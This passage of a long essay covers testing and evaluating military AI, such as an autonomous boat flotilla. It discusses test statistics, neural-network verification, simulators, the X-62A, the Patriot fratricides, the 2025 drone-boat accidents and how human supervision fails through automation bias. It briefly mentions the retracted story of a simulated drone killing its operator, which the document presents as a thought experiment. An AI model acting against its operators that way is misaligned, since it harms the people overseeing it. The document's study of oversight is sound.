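Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. One program controlled the robot and gathered data, and a second used the same algorithm but learned only from the recordings. The second did significantly worse, even when both learned from identical data at the same time. Recordings of an expert did not help, because the program soon chose actions the expert would not have taken. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found a similar tendency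 towards extreme actions in standard test data. The recorded actions averaged 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while a policy that chose the action with the highest estimated value almost always chose one of the maximum size.

Theorists measure the gap with a concentrability coefficient. A common version divides how often the best policy would take an action in a given situation by how often the recordings contain it, and takes the largest such ratio. If the best policy would use a certain manoeuvre in 10% of cases and the recordings contain it in 0.1%, the ratio is 100. If the recordings never contain it, the ratio is infinite, and according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program then cannot improve on the recorded behaviour without further assumptions.

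The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that one such method does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any recorded starting point, but only in a finite world where each action always has the same result. The proof does not cover operations at sea or against an enemy, where the same action can have different results. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that cautious policies can become brittle in situations missing from the data. If a policy will keep learning from experience, they want it to have a memory of recent events and some freedom to try uncertain actions. That may suit a warehouse robot, but an armed boat would be trying those actions near foreign warships. Its memory would also change its behaviour even if its parameters stayed fixed,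 so testers would no longer be testing a system whose behaviour was fixed.

Gaps in the data also limit how well a policy's quality can be estimated from recordings. The method in *RoboFQE* (2026) scores robot policies without running them, but it is reliable only when the policies take actions that the data covers. Robot recordings consist mostly of successes. Adding poor attempts made the estimates more accurate, so a navy should keep its recordings of failed interceptions.

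Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, criticise existing methods for relying on undocumented live trials to adjust their settings. They instead train several models of the environment and use how much the models' predictions differ to measure uncertainty. On simulated robots, the average error of their forecasts was less than a quarter of an older method's. But the approach assumes that the training recordings come from the environment in which the policy will operate, which is no longer true if an enemy changes tactics.

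Testers should also examine the worst rewards, not just the average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying radio mast. Hovering earns 10.0 on average and never less than 8, while moving towards one group of users earns 10.5 on average but once brings −10. A policy trained only to maximise the average reward would move. For the flotilla, that rare bad result could be a collision with a patrol ship.

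### What explanations can show

When a model fails one of these checks, the cause is hard to find because the model is opaque. Explanation methods can provide clues. For example, a heat map marks the parts of an image that most affected the answer. If the map for "drone" highlights the grey sky, the tester can investigate whether the model relies on the sky to identify drones. Testers can also alter the image, for instance by painting out the rotors, and see whether the answer changes.

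Interpretability researchers in 2025 and 2026 have studied the internal workings of models, especially language models, in more detail. They train a second model to split the first one's internal activity into features that a person might be able to name, such as "rotor" or "low sun". They then switch a feature off to see what changes, or trace how several features combine to produce an answer.

All these methods can mislead. A heat map centred on a helicopter shows that the model responded to that part of the image, but not whether it responded to the shape or the paint. Some heat maps mostly trace outlines. A tester can check for this by randomising the model's weights and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it reveals little about what the model learned. Researchers name features based on their own interpretation, so a feature called "low sun" may also respond to flares.

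Language models can also explain their answers, but a fluent explanation may support a wrong answer. Stadelmann and colleagues gave a model a riddle in which a surgeon, described as a boy's father, says that he cannot operate on his son. When they asked who the surgeon was, the model answered that she was the boy's mother and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. It had matched the question to a well-known riddle with different facts. If a model mistook a fishing fleet for a landing force and explained its conclusion just as fluently, an officer might be more likely to trust it.

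One response is to rely on tested performance and worry less about explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Stadelmann and colleagues describe machine learning as an empirical science, in which no theory predicts how well a particular model will perform, so evaluation has to rely mostly on measurement. A persuasive explanation could do harm if it gave officers more confidence than the test results justified.

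One argument for explaining a model's decisions is that test results apply to the conditions of the test, and an enemy will look for others. Unlike a disease in a medical trial, an enemy can study the results and repaint its equipment. Two models may both score 98%, one by recognising rotors and the other by recognising grey sky, and an explanation might reveal the difference before a change in the weather causes errors. Kroll and Berzins support part of this argument, since they think explanation can help people supervise automated systems. But they complain that work on explanation often focuses too narrowly on the model and neglects whether its data represent the world. Neither a heat map nor a test score can establish whether the data are representative.

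The Air Force has also considered limiting AI to narrow uses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that an official named Cropsey thinks operators could then judge by intuition what the results should look like and check the system's work. This kind of check could work for the boats' recognition model, because an officer can look at the picture and see a helicopter. It would work less well for the software that positions all twelve boats, because the officer has no simple way to tell a good arrangement from a bad one.

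The recognition model should pass or fail on its performance, and explanations are most useful for choosing the next test. If a heat map suggests that the model relies on grey sky, the testers can fly the same drones on a clear day. If the score holds, the map was misleading or the sky did not matter. If the score drops sharply, the testers have found a fault that was not visible in the 98% score.

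## How many tests are enough and what can be proved

The flotilla's specification allows the system to request permission to fire on a crewed helicopter in at most 1 in 1,000 approaches. Tests on stored images can't show whether it stays within that limit at sea, so the navy has to fly helicopters past the boats and count the mistakes. A short calculation gives the number of flights needed and shows that no navy could carry out enough of them to verify very small failure rates.

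### What a clean record supports

If the system makes a mistake in a fraction p of approaches, and the approaches are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean record has a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with a higher failure rate than this would have made at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. The table applies the formula to trials at a rate of ten a day.

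| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Below about 6% | 5 days |
| 300 | Below 1% | 1 month |
| 2,995 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 10 months |
| About 3 million | Below 1 in a million | 820 years |

The flotilla's requirement is therefore expensive but feasible to test. A programme manager who stopped after 50 trials without a failure could not rule out a failure rate fifty times the limit.

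A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A system that errs in 1 approach in 2,000 has half the error rate the navy allows, yet it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 approaches. To allow one mistake with the same standard of proof, the navy needs about 4,740 approaches. It must choose between the two plans before the trial, because adding flights only after a mistake gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

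### Repeated runs that add little

Simulated approaches are much cheaper, and a navy can easily run 1,000 of them, for example by running 50 scenarios 20 times each with small changes in wind and sensor noise. If no run fails, the formula appears to support a failure rate below 0.3%, but the 20 runs of each scenario share the same coast, sun and flight path, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

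Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which correlation reduces the value of a sample. For groups of m runs with a correlation of ρ inside each group, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8,

if the correlation is 0.2. The 1,000 runs are then worth about 208 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3/208, or about 1.4%. With the same computing time, the engineers could have run 200 scenarios five times each. The design effect would then be 1.8 and the limit about 0.5%.

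This correction is approximate, since survey statisticians developed it for averages, not rare failures. The correlation is also hard to estimate, because a clean record contains no failures to compare. Testers can estimate it from an earlier version that did fail, or from a quantity that varies in every run, such as the model's confidence. They should report the limit for several plausible correlations. In the worst case, with a correlation of 1, the 1,000 runs count as only 50 independent runs, and the limit is about 6%.

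### Failure rates too small to test

Engineers faced a harder form of this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Engineers testing one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

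Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to one experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first and leave those that rarely cause one.

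If three teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority, two programs must fail together to cause harm. This redundancy protects less than it would if failures were independent, because programmers tend to stumble on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Testers also cannot easily check for rare joint failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

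Littlewood and Strigini express the limit in another way. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure should put the chance that it survives a further time t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. It used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance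 of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are more common than deaths, so less than 4 million miles without one would show that the cars met the human injury rate.

Weapons rarely have to meet the safety standard set for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple, conservative designs that prevent accidents may leave a force exposed to the enemy. Still, even a low failure rate can produce several errors across a fleet. If each of the twelve boats meets 200 helicopters in its service life, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce between two and three wrong requests to fire on average. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, the navy would need a rate of about 4 in a million. Demonstrating that would take some 720,000 approaches without a wrong request, or nearly 200 years at ten a day. The watch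 officer may refuse a wrong request, but to rely on that, the navy would also need evidence of how consistently officers do so.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Helicopters rarely pass the boats, and a simulator that ran ten approaches a second could finish 720,000 in 20 hours. The navy would still have to establish that the simulator was realistic to the same degree, and know the right answer for each run.

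### Why an enemy upsets the arithmetic

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant and that the trials represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can yet calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), testers examine a particular version of a system, in particular conditions, at particular points and with particular measures, and each of these must match what happens in service. After an update, the version in service is no longer the one tested, and AI agents make a match even harder to achieve because they may behave differently from run to run.

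An enemy has reason to deliberately break the match between trial conditions and conditions of use, which peacetime users break by accident. In the earlier invented figures, the boats' model mistakes a helicopter for a drone once in 10,000 approaches in ordinary light and once in 50 in low sun. If 1% of the 2,995 trials, or about 30, take place in low sun, the model has a 41% chance of completing all the trials without a mistake. A rival who wanted to provoke an incident could send crewed helicopters past the boats only at dawn, and the system would request permission to fire on 1 in 50 of them, twenty times the limit. The 30 low-sun trials could not rule this out even if the model made no mistakes in them, because by themselves they support only an error rate below about 10% in that light.

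Kroll and Berzins expect adversaries to create conditions that fall outside the assumptions of a safety argument. Engineers can simulate such conditions, but they cannot ensure that the simulated data resemble what an enemy will present to the system in a future war.

A larger sample from the same mix of conditions does not solve this. If the specification limits the error rate in each important condition, each of those conditions needs its own 2,995 error-free trials.

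### Getting more from fewer trials

Testers can run fewer trials if they choose combinations of conditions instead of drawing them at random. The flotilla's envelope has 1,080 combinations of light, sea state, visibility, object and enemy tactic. In ordinary software, many faults appear whenever two particular conditions coincide. Each trial sets all five factors, so it covers ten pairs of conditions, and a well-chosen set of 30 trials covers every possible pair. Covering every possible set of three conditions takes at least 120 trials.

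Such a plan finds faults that appear reliably under a given pair of conditions, but it is weak at testing a learned model, which may fail only sometimes under those conditions. If the model fails on 1 in 50 flights by a helicopter in low sun, a single test flight has a 98% chance of missing the failure. The trials also aren't a random sample of real use, so testers can't apply the 3/n formula to them. And the plan leaves out any factor nobody listed, such as the fishermen's drones.

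A sequential design lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The navy might want to distinguish a good system, which makes 1 mistake in 10,000 approaches, from a bad one, which makes 1 in 1,000, and accept a 5% risk of error either way. Under the standard rule, the navy passes the system after about 3,270 approaches without a mistake. Each mistake adds about 2,560 approaches to that requirement, and a second mistake within about the first 1,850 fails the system. A model that errs once in 50 approaches would usually fail after about 100.

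The rule reduces the number of test flights mainly for bad systems. A good system must complete slightly more flights than under the fixed plan, because rare failures take just as long to rule out. The rule also works only if the navy sets it in advance. Otherwise, a contractor can keep testing until the record happens to look good, then stop.

Bayesian methods let testers count earlier evidence. Suppose the previous version of the flotilla's software completed 4,000 clean approaches, and the testers treat each as worth a quarter of a new one. They start with the equivalent of 1,000 trials, so they need only 1,995 more. Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything that engineers know about a car before it drives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence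 beforehand. It argues that the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

This is a fair objection to starting from nothing, but the testers need to justify counting each old approach as a quarter. If they had counted each one in full, the new software would have passed without a single flight. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also calculate that an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. A developer's good reputation adds little. If an observer starts with no opinion of a method and it succeeds on all of five projects, the chance that it succeeds on the sixth is 6/7. When the model has been retrained and the enemy has changed, the old evidence may deserve almost no weight.

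Rare-event simulation runs more simulations in conditions where failures are likely, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. For the flotilla, engineers could simulate 1,500 approaches in low sun and expect about 30 mistakes, a rate of 2%. Since low sun accounts for 1% of real approaches, it contributes 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000, to the overall rate. If the engineers drew conditions at random, they would need 150,000 runs to see as many of these mistakes. A related method saves near misses, here the runs in which a boat starts to follow a helicopter, restarts the simulation from each one, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps.

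But engineers can concentrate tests only on dangers they already suspect. If the model also fails near flares and nobody simulates flares, the estimated failure rate will look precise but be too low. The correction also requires the real share of low-sun approaches, which a rival can change at will. Engineers still need some dawn flights to check the simulated glare.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software with the strictest safety requirements, but also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

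### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can sometimes establish how a neural network behaves without sampling its inputs. A network whose weights no longer change is a fixed calculation, made of weighted sums and simple steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A program tries to prove that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region, or to find an input there for which it does not. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it also covers any input in the region that an enemy might choose.

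For image models the usual property is local robustness. It concerns one picture x and a small distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every picture x′ in which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Testers could never try every slight variant of even a tiny picture. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ variants.

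Verification programs work with ranges instead. Take a toy network with a single input x, the brightness of a picture, which may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The margin by which "helicopter" beats "drone" is

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.35.

The first term lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0 and 0.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.05, which is not enough for a proof. But this bound combines the lowest first term with the highest second term, and no single x produces both. The program splits the range at 0.5 and computes a bound for each half. Below 0.5, the second term is zero, so the margin is at least 0.05. Above 0.5, the first term is at least 0.5, so the margin is again at least 0.05. The label is therefore "helicopter" for every brightness in the range. Real networks have thousands or millions of such steps, and the number of cases can double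 with each split.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses 45 small networks with about 13,000 parameters each. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then advises whether to turn and how sharply. Because every input has a physical meaning, an engineer can write a property such as "if the other aircraft is close and directly ahead, the network never advises flying straight on". A proof of that property covers every combination of speeds and angles that meets those conditions.

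Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, show how far the field has moved beyond this example. The organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The problems concerned image robustness, malware detection, power grids and the stability of control systems. A new format also lets users state properties that compare several networks. A navy might use it to ask whether a retrained model agrees with the old one throughout some region of inputs.

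The tools attempted networks of these sizes, but a tool may run out of time before it finishes. On the largest network, an image classifier, the organisers set just 18 problems and allowed an average of 20 minutes for each. At that rate, checking 10,000 pictures could take one machine more than four months. For larger networks, the tool NNV can use a statistical method instead, but this gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

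Proofs can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini warned of errors in the software that produces them, and the competition's organisers take this danger seriously, deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and awarding 10 for a right one. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both would score. Ladner and colleagues report stricter rules for 2026 but concede that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details.

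A sound proof of local robustness shows that the network gives one picture and its near-copies the same label, but that label may be wrong, so the boats may still have misidentified the target. Even a network that labelled every picture "drone" would be perfectly robust. Similarly, if a network labels a helicopter in low sun "drone", a proof may establish that it labels every near-copy "drone" too.

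The region also leaves out many pictures of the same object and can include pictures of a different one. When a helicopter banks or the sun comes out, many pixels change by far more than ε. At long range, a drone and a helicopter may differ by only a few faint pixels, so a network that ignored such small changes would be robust but would confuse the two. The navy wants a proof that every picture of a helicopter gets the label "helicopter", but nobody can define mathematically which pictures those are.

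The general difficulty, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not the product in the world. Proof is therefore most useful where the description is short and the inputs have physical meaning. If a small network steers the boats, the navy could try to prove that it never orders more than 15 knots within 3 km of a crewed rival vessel. Even with a valid proof, a boat could still approach at full speed if the radar misjudged the distance or the recognition model mistook the patrol ship for a fishing boat.

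## Testing the complete system with its operators

A flotilla can fail even with a good recognition model and a proven steering network. The coordinating software must also deliver the model's output to a screen ashore, and the watch officer must understand it in time. Testers check these links in stages, starting in simulation, where mistakes do little harm, and finishing at sea with the officers who will stand the watch.

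### From simulation to live exercises

Testing starts with software simulations of the whole system, including the boats, the sea and the drones. Engineers can run thousands of encounters overnight and repeat any that went wrong. In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, they connect the real computer, radio and gun controls to a simulator that sends them artificial sensor signals and reads their commands. This can show whether the processor falls behind when ten drones appear at once. Engineers can also introduce faults deliberately, such as delaying a position report by two seconds to see whether the boat stops. Air-defence testers use such simulators to present a battery with more targets, and more friendly aircraft, than they could put in the air.

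A live exercise adds real weather, an opposing team and ordinary officers, but it can still be unrealistic. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of software in military accidents, describes how American government auditors criticised tests of Aegis, the naval air-defence system aboard the Vincennes when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that a test was about to begin when they saw aircraft leaving the range. If officers know when drones will arrive, an exercise doesn't show how they would react to drones that appear unexpectedly late in a long, quiet watch.

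Exercises must also last as long as real operations. In 1991 an American Patriot missile battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the failure to a timing error that grew while the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The flotilla's trials should therefore include several twelve-hour patrols in a row.

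### Validating the simulator

A simulator needs validation too. Engineers can run live approaches, then replay each one in the simulator with the same track, sun and waves. They must write down the simulator's predictions before the live runs, or they may adjust the simulator until it agrees with the results.

Suppose the simulator predicts that the boats' model will mistake a helicopter for a drone in 2% of low-sun approaches. The navy flies 60 approaches at dawn, and the model makes four mistakes. If the prediction were right, four or more mistakes would occur only about 3% of the time, so the engineers should suspect that the simulated glare is inaccurate. No mistakes would be only weak evidence that the prediction is right, because even with a true rate of 4%, the model would make no mistakes in 60 approaches about 9% of the time.

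Since mistakes are rare, engineers also compare simulated and real values of quantities that vary in every run, such as the model's score for "helicopter". The spread of the scores has to match as well as the average. If the simulated scores follow a bell curve and a mistake occurs whenever a score falls at least three standard deviations below the average, the simulator predicts about 1 mistake in 740 approaches. If real scores have the same average but twice the standard deviation, the same cutoff gives about 1 mistake in 15.

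Comparing a simulator with live trials supports its results only in conditions like those of the trials. A simulator validated in half-metre waves may be wrong in two-metre waves, and the way its simulated enemy behaves is still a guess.

### Learned programs in the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 fighter that the United States Air Force modified for flight research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used it to test learned programs for air combat. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programs went from flying simulated F-16s to flying the real aircraft in less than three years, and first flew it in December 2022. The news site DefenseScoop reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

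The tests became gradually more dangerous. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the programs first flew defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 and then met it nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the program at any time. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the flights were critical to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". Because the aircraft also has a safety trip system, the team could use flight data to update a program and fly it again within hours.

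Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but does not say who won, how many errors the programs made or how much their flying differed from the simulator's predictions. A pilot may also choose not to use the switch when a program makes small errors. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights with unchanged software, the absence of disconnections would support only the claim that they occur on fewer than about 13% of flights. But the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights tested a series of programs.

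The opponent and surroundings were also easier than in war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat. A later campaign began to address the lack of sensors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights with a live infrared sensor. The trials are good evidence that a learned program can fly a fighter under close supervision, but much weaker evidence of how often it would fail in combat.

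### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. But Patriot works in lower airspace, among friendly aircraft. In early studies, Hawley, an Army psychologist, helped show that the automatic mode's rules were too brittle for conventional air threats, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. After using the mode against Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

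Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards a base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the display showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. The battery sent an electronic identification query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

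Several faults had combined. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not show. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second identification method. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the airspace. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

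Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi and fired on it, but nobody died.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to intercept, the interceptor's seeker picked up a Navy F/A-18 instead. The shot killed the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

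Patriot did its main job well. Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, judged in a public summary that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft as an enemy. If there were 2 million such chances, two wrong shots would be an error rate of one in a million, which is too low to demonstrate in live trials.

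Testers had found the main weakness, however. The Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. *Machine Failing* quotes Scharre's finding that operational testing had also identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. The false missile track was harder to foresee.

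The Board also criticised Patriot as poorly matched to the war in Iraq. Patriot units could not easily share what they saw with other air-defence systems. Their largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. A test built around a mass missile attack would have rewarded crews for firing quickly. The full report remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the Army's tests matched the air traffic over Iraq.

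*Machine Failing* blames a development process in which operators gave their views only near the end, when the basic design was too expensive to change. For the flotilla, avoiding this means having watch officers try a mock-up of the display before anyone writes the final software. Early tests help only if someone acts on the results. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

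### The drone-boat trials of 2025

Two accidents off California in 2025 involved boats similar to those in the invented flotilla. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The uncrewed vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports a preliminary finding, given by a Navy spokesperson, that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command". The spokesperson did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

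In July, another uncrewed boat stalled during a Navy test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat struck its starboard side and vaulted over its deck. Jeans reported for Reuters that August, using videos and interviews, that Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. One unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomous software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. Two other sources said the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The Pentagon did not explain why.

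Neither accident required an enemy or a difficult target. The reports do not describe the earlier bench tests, so it is unclear whether better tests would have prevented them. Still, the flotilla's engineers could reproduce both accidents on a bench by sending a start command to a boat marked as under tow, and by cutting the messages between the navigation software and the engine while a stationary boat lies ahead.

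An accident in a trial does not prove that a programme should end. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that punishing every setback leads teams to report fewer errors without making fewer. He was responding to a widely repeated story that an Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The officer who told the story later said he had described a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

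### Testing the watch officer's supervision

If the flotilla just meets its limit on wrong requests to fire and officers refuse 90% of them, the chance of at least one wrong shot over the twelve boats' service lives is about 21%. If officers refuse only half, the chance rises to about 70%. Richard and colleagues therefore treat an operator's reliance on a system as a part of the system's performance that testers should measure.

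Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by asking members of the public in several countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were not trained officers, but the result suggests that a short course on AI could make a watch officer too trusting. The navy should test officers before and after the course.

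The share of recommendations that an officer refuses does not by itself show good supervision. Suppose two officers each receive 100 requests to fire, and the testers know that 10 of the requests are wrong.

| | Wrong requests refused | Correct requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 10% |
| Officer B | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% |

Officer A stops nearly every error, while Officer B does no better than someone refusing at random. Testers therefore have to plant requests they know are wrong. If one request in ten is wrong, officers soon learn to be suspicious, so a realistic test might plant one wrong request in each twelve-hour watch. To show with 95% confidence that officers miss fewer than 5% of errors, the officers would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row, which would take 59 watches.

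Officers also need enough time to decide. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 50 seconds to close from 3 km to 500 m, the last point at which the gun can safely stop it. If the system takes 10 seconds to identify the drone and display the request, the officer has 40 seconds to answer. The flotilla holds fire if the officer does not answer, whereas Patriot in automatic mode fired unless the operator intervened. Officers who average 25 seconds will still let one drone in ten through if one decision in ten takes more than 40. If ten drones arrive together, the officer has four seconds for each.

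The display can waste those seconds. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, examine a hypothetical air traffic control assistant whose recommendations change frequently or take too long to understand. Controllers might ignore all its advice or follow advice they do not understand. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. A drop from 8% to 1% in the share of requests that the flotilla's officers refuse could mean that the model has improved or that the officers have stopped checking the requests.

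### Why a person at the console is not proof of control

American air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the term and that officials accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. People are bad at watching for hours while nothing happens and then intervening within seconds.

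People took part in both fatal Patriot decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules, but it had a minute to decide, saw a misleading symbol and had little outside information. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had authority over the launchers but did not know, or did not remember, what his order would make them do.

A person is also a weaker safeguard if he sees only what the machine sees. Suppose the watch officer refuses 95% of wrong requests in ordinary light but only half in low sun, because the same glare spoils the picture on his screen. If 1% of approaches come in low sun, the model's error rates used earlier give a rate of wrong shots of

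0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.50 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. The officer stops only about 65% of the wrong requests, because most of them come when he can see least. A flight plan or a call to the rescue service would give him information that does not depend on the camera.

Requiring a person to approve every shot would not always solve the problem. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack can overwhelm human operators and that some defences must be highly automated. He wants crews to learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to check it. Such training may become more important. Bloomberg News reported in 2026 that revised American targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, but that it also warns against relying too much on AI output.

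An officer can learn how far to trust a system only if its performance stays reasonably stable. Richard and colleagues therefore leave the assessment of human supervision of AI agents for later research, because these agents may change as they accumulate memory. The flotilla's model is frozen, so this problem arises only when the navy retrains it. The navy then has to retest the officers as well as the model.

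## Searching for weaknesses an enemy could use

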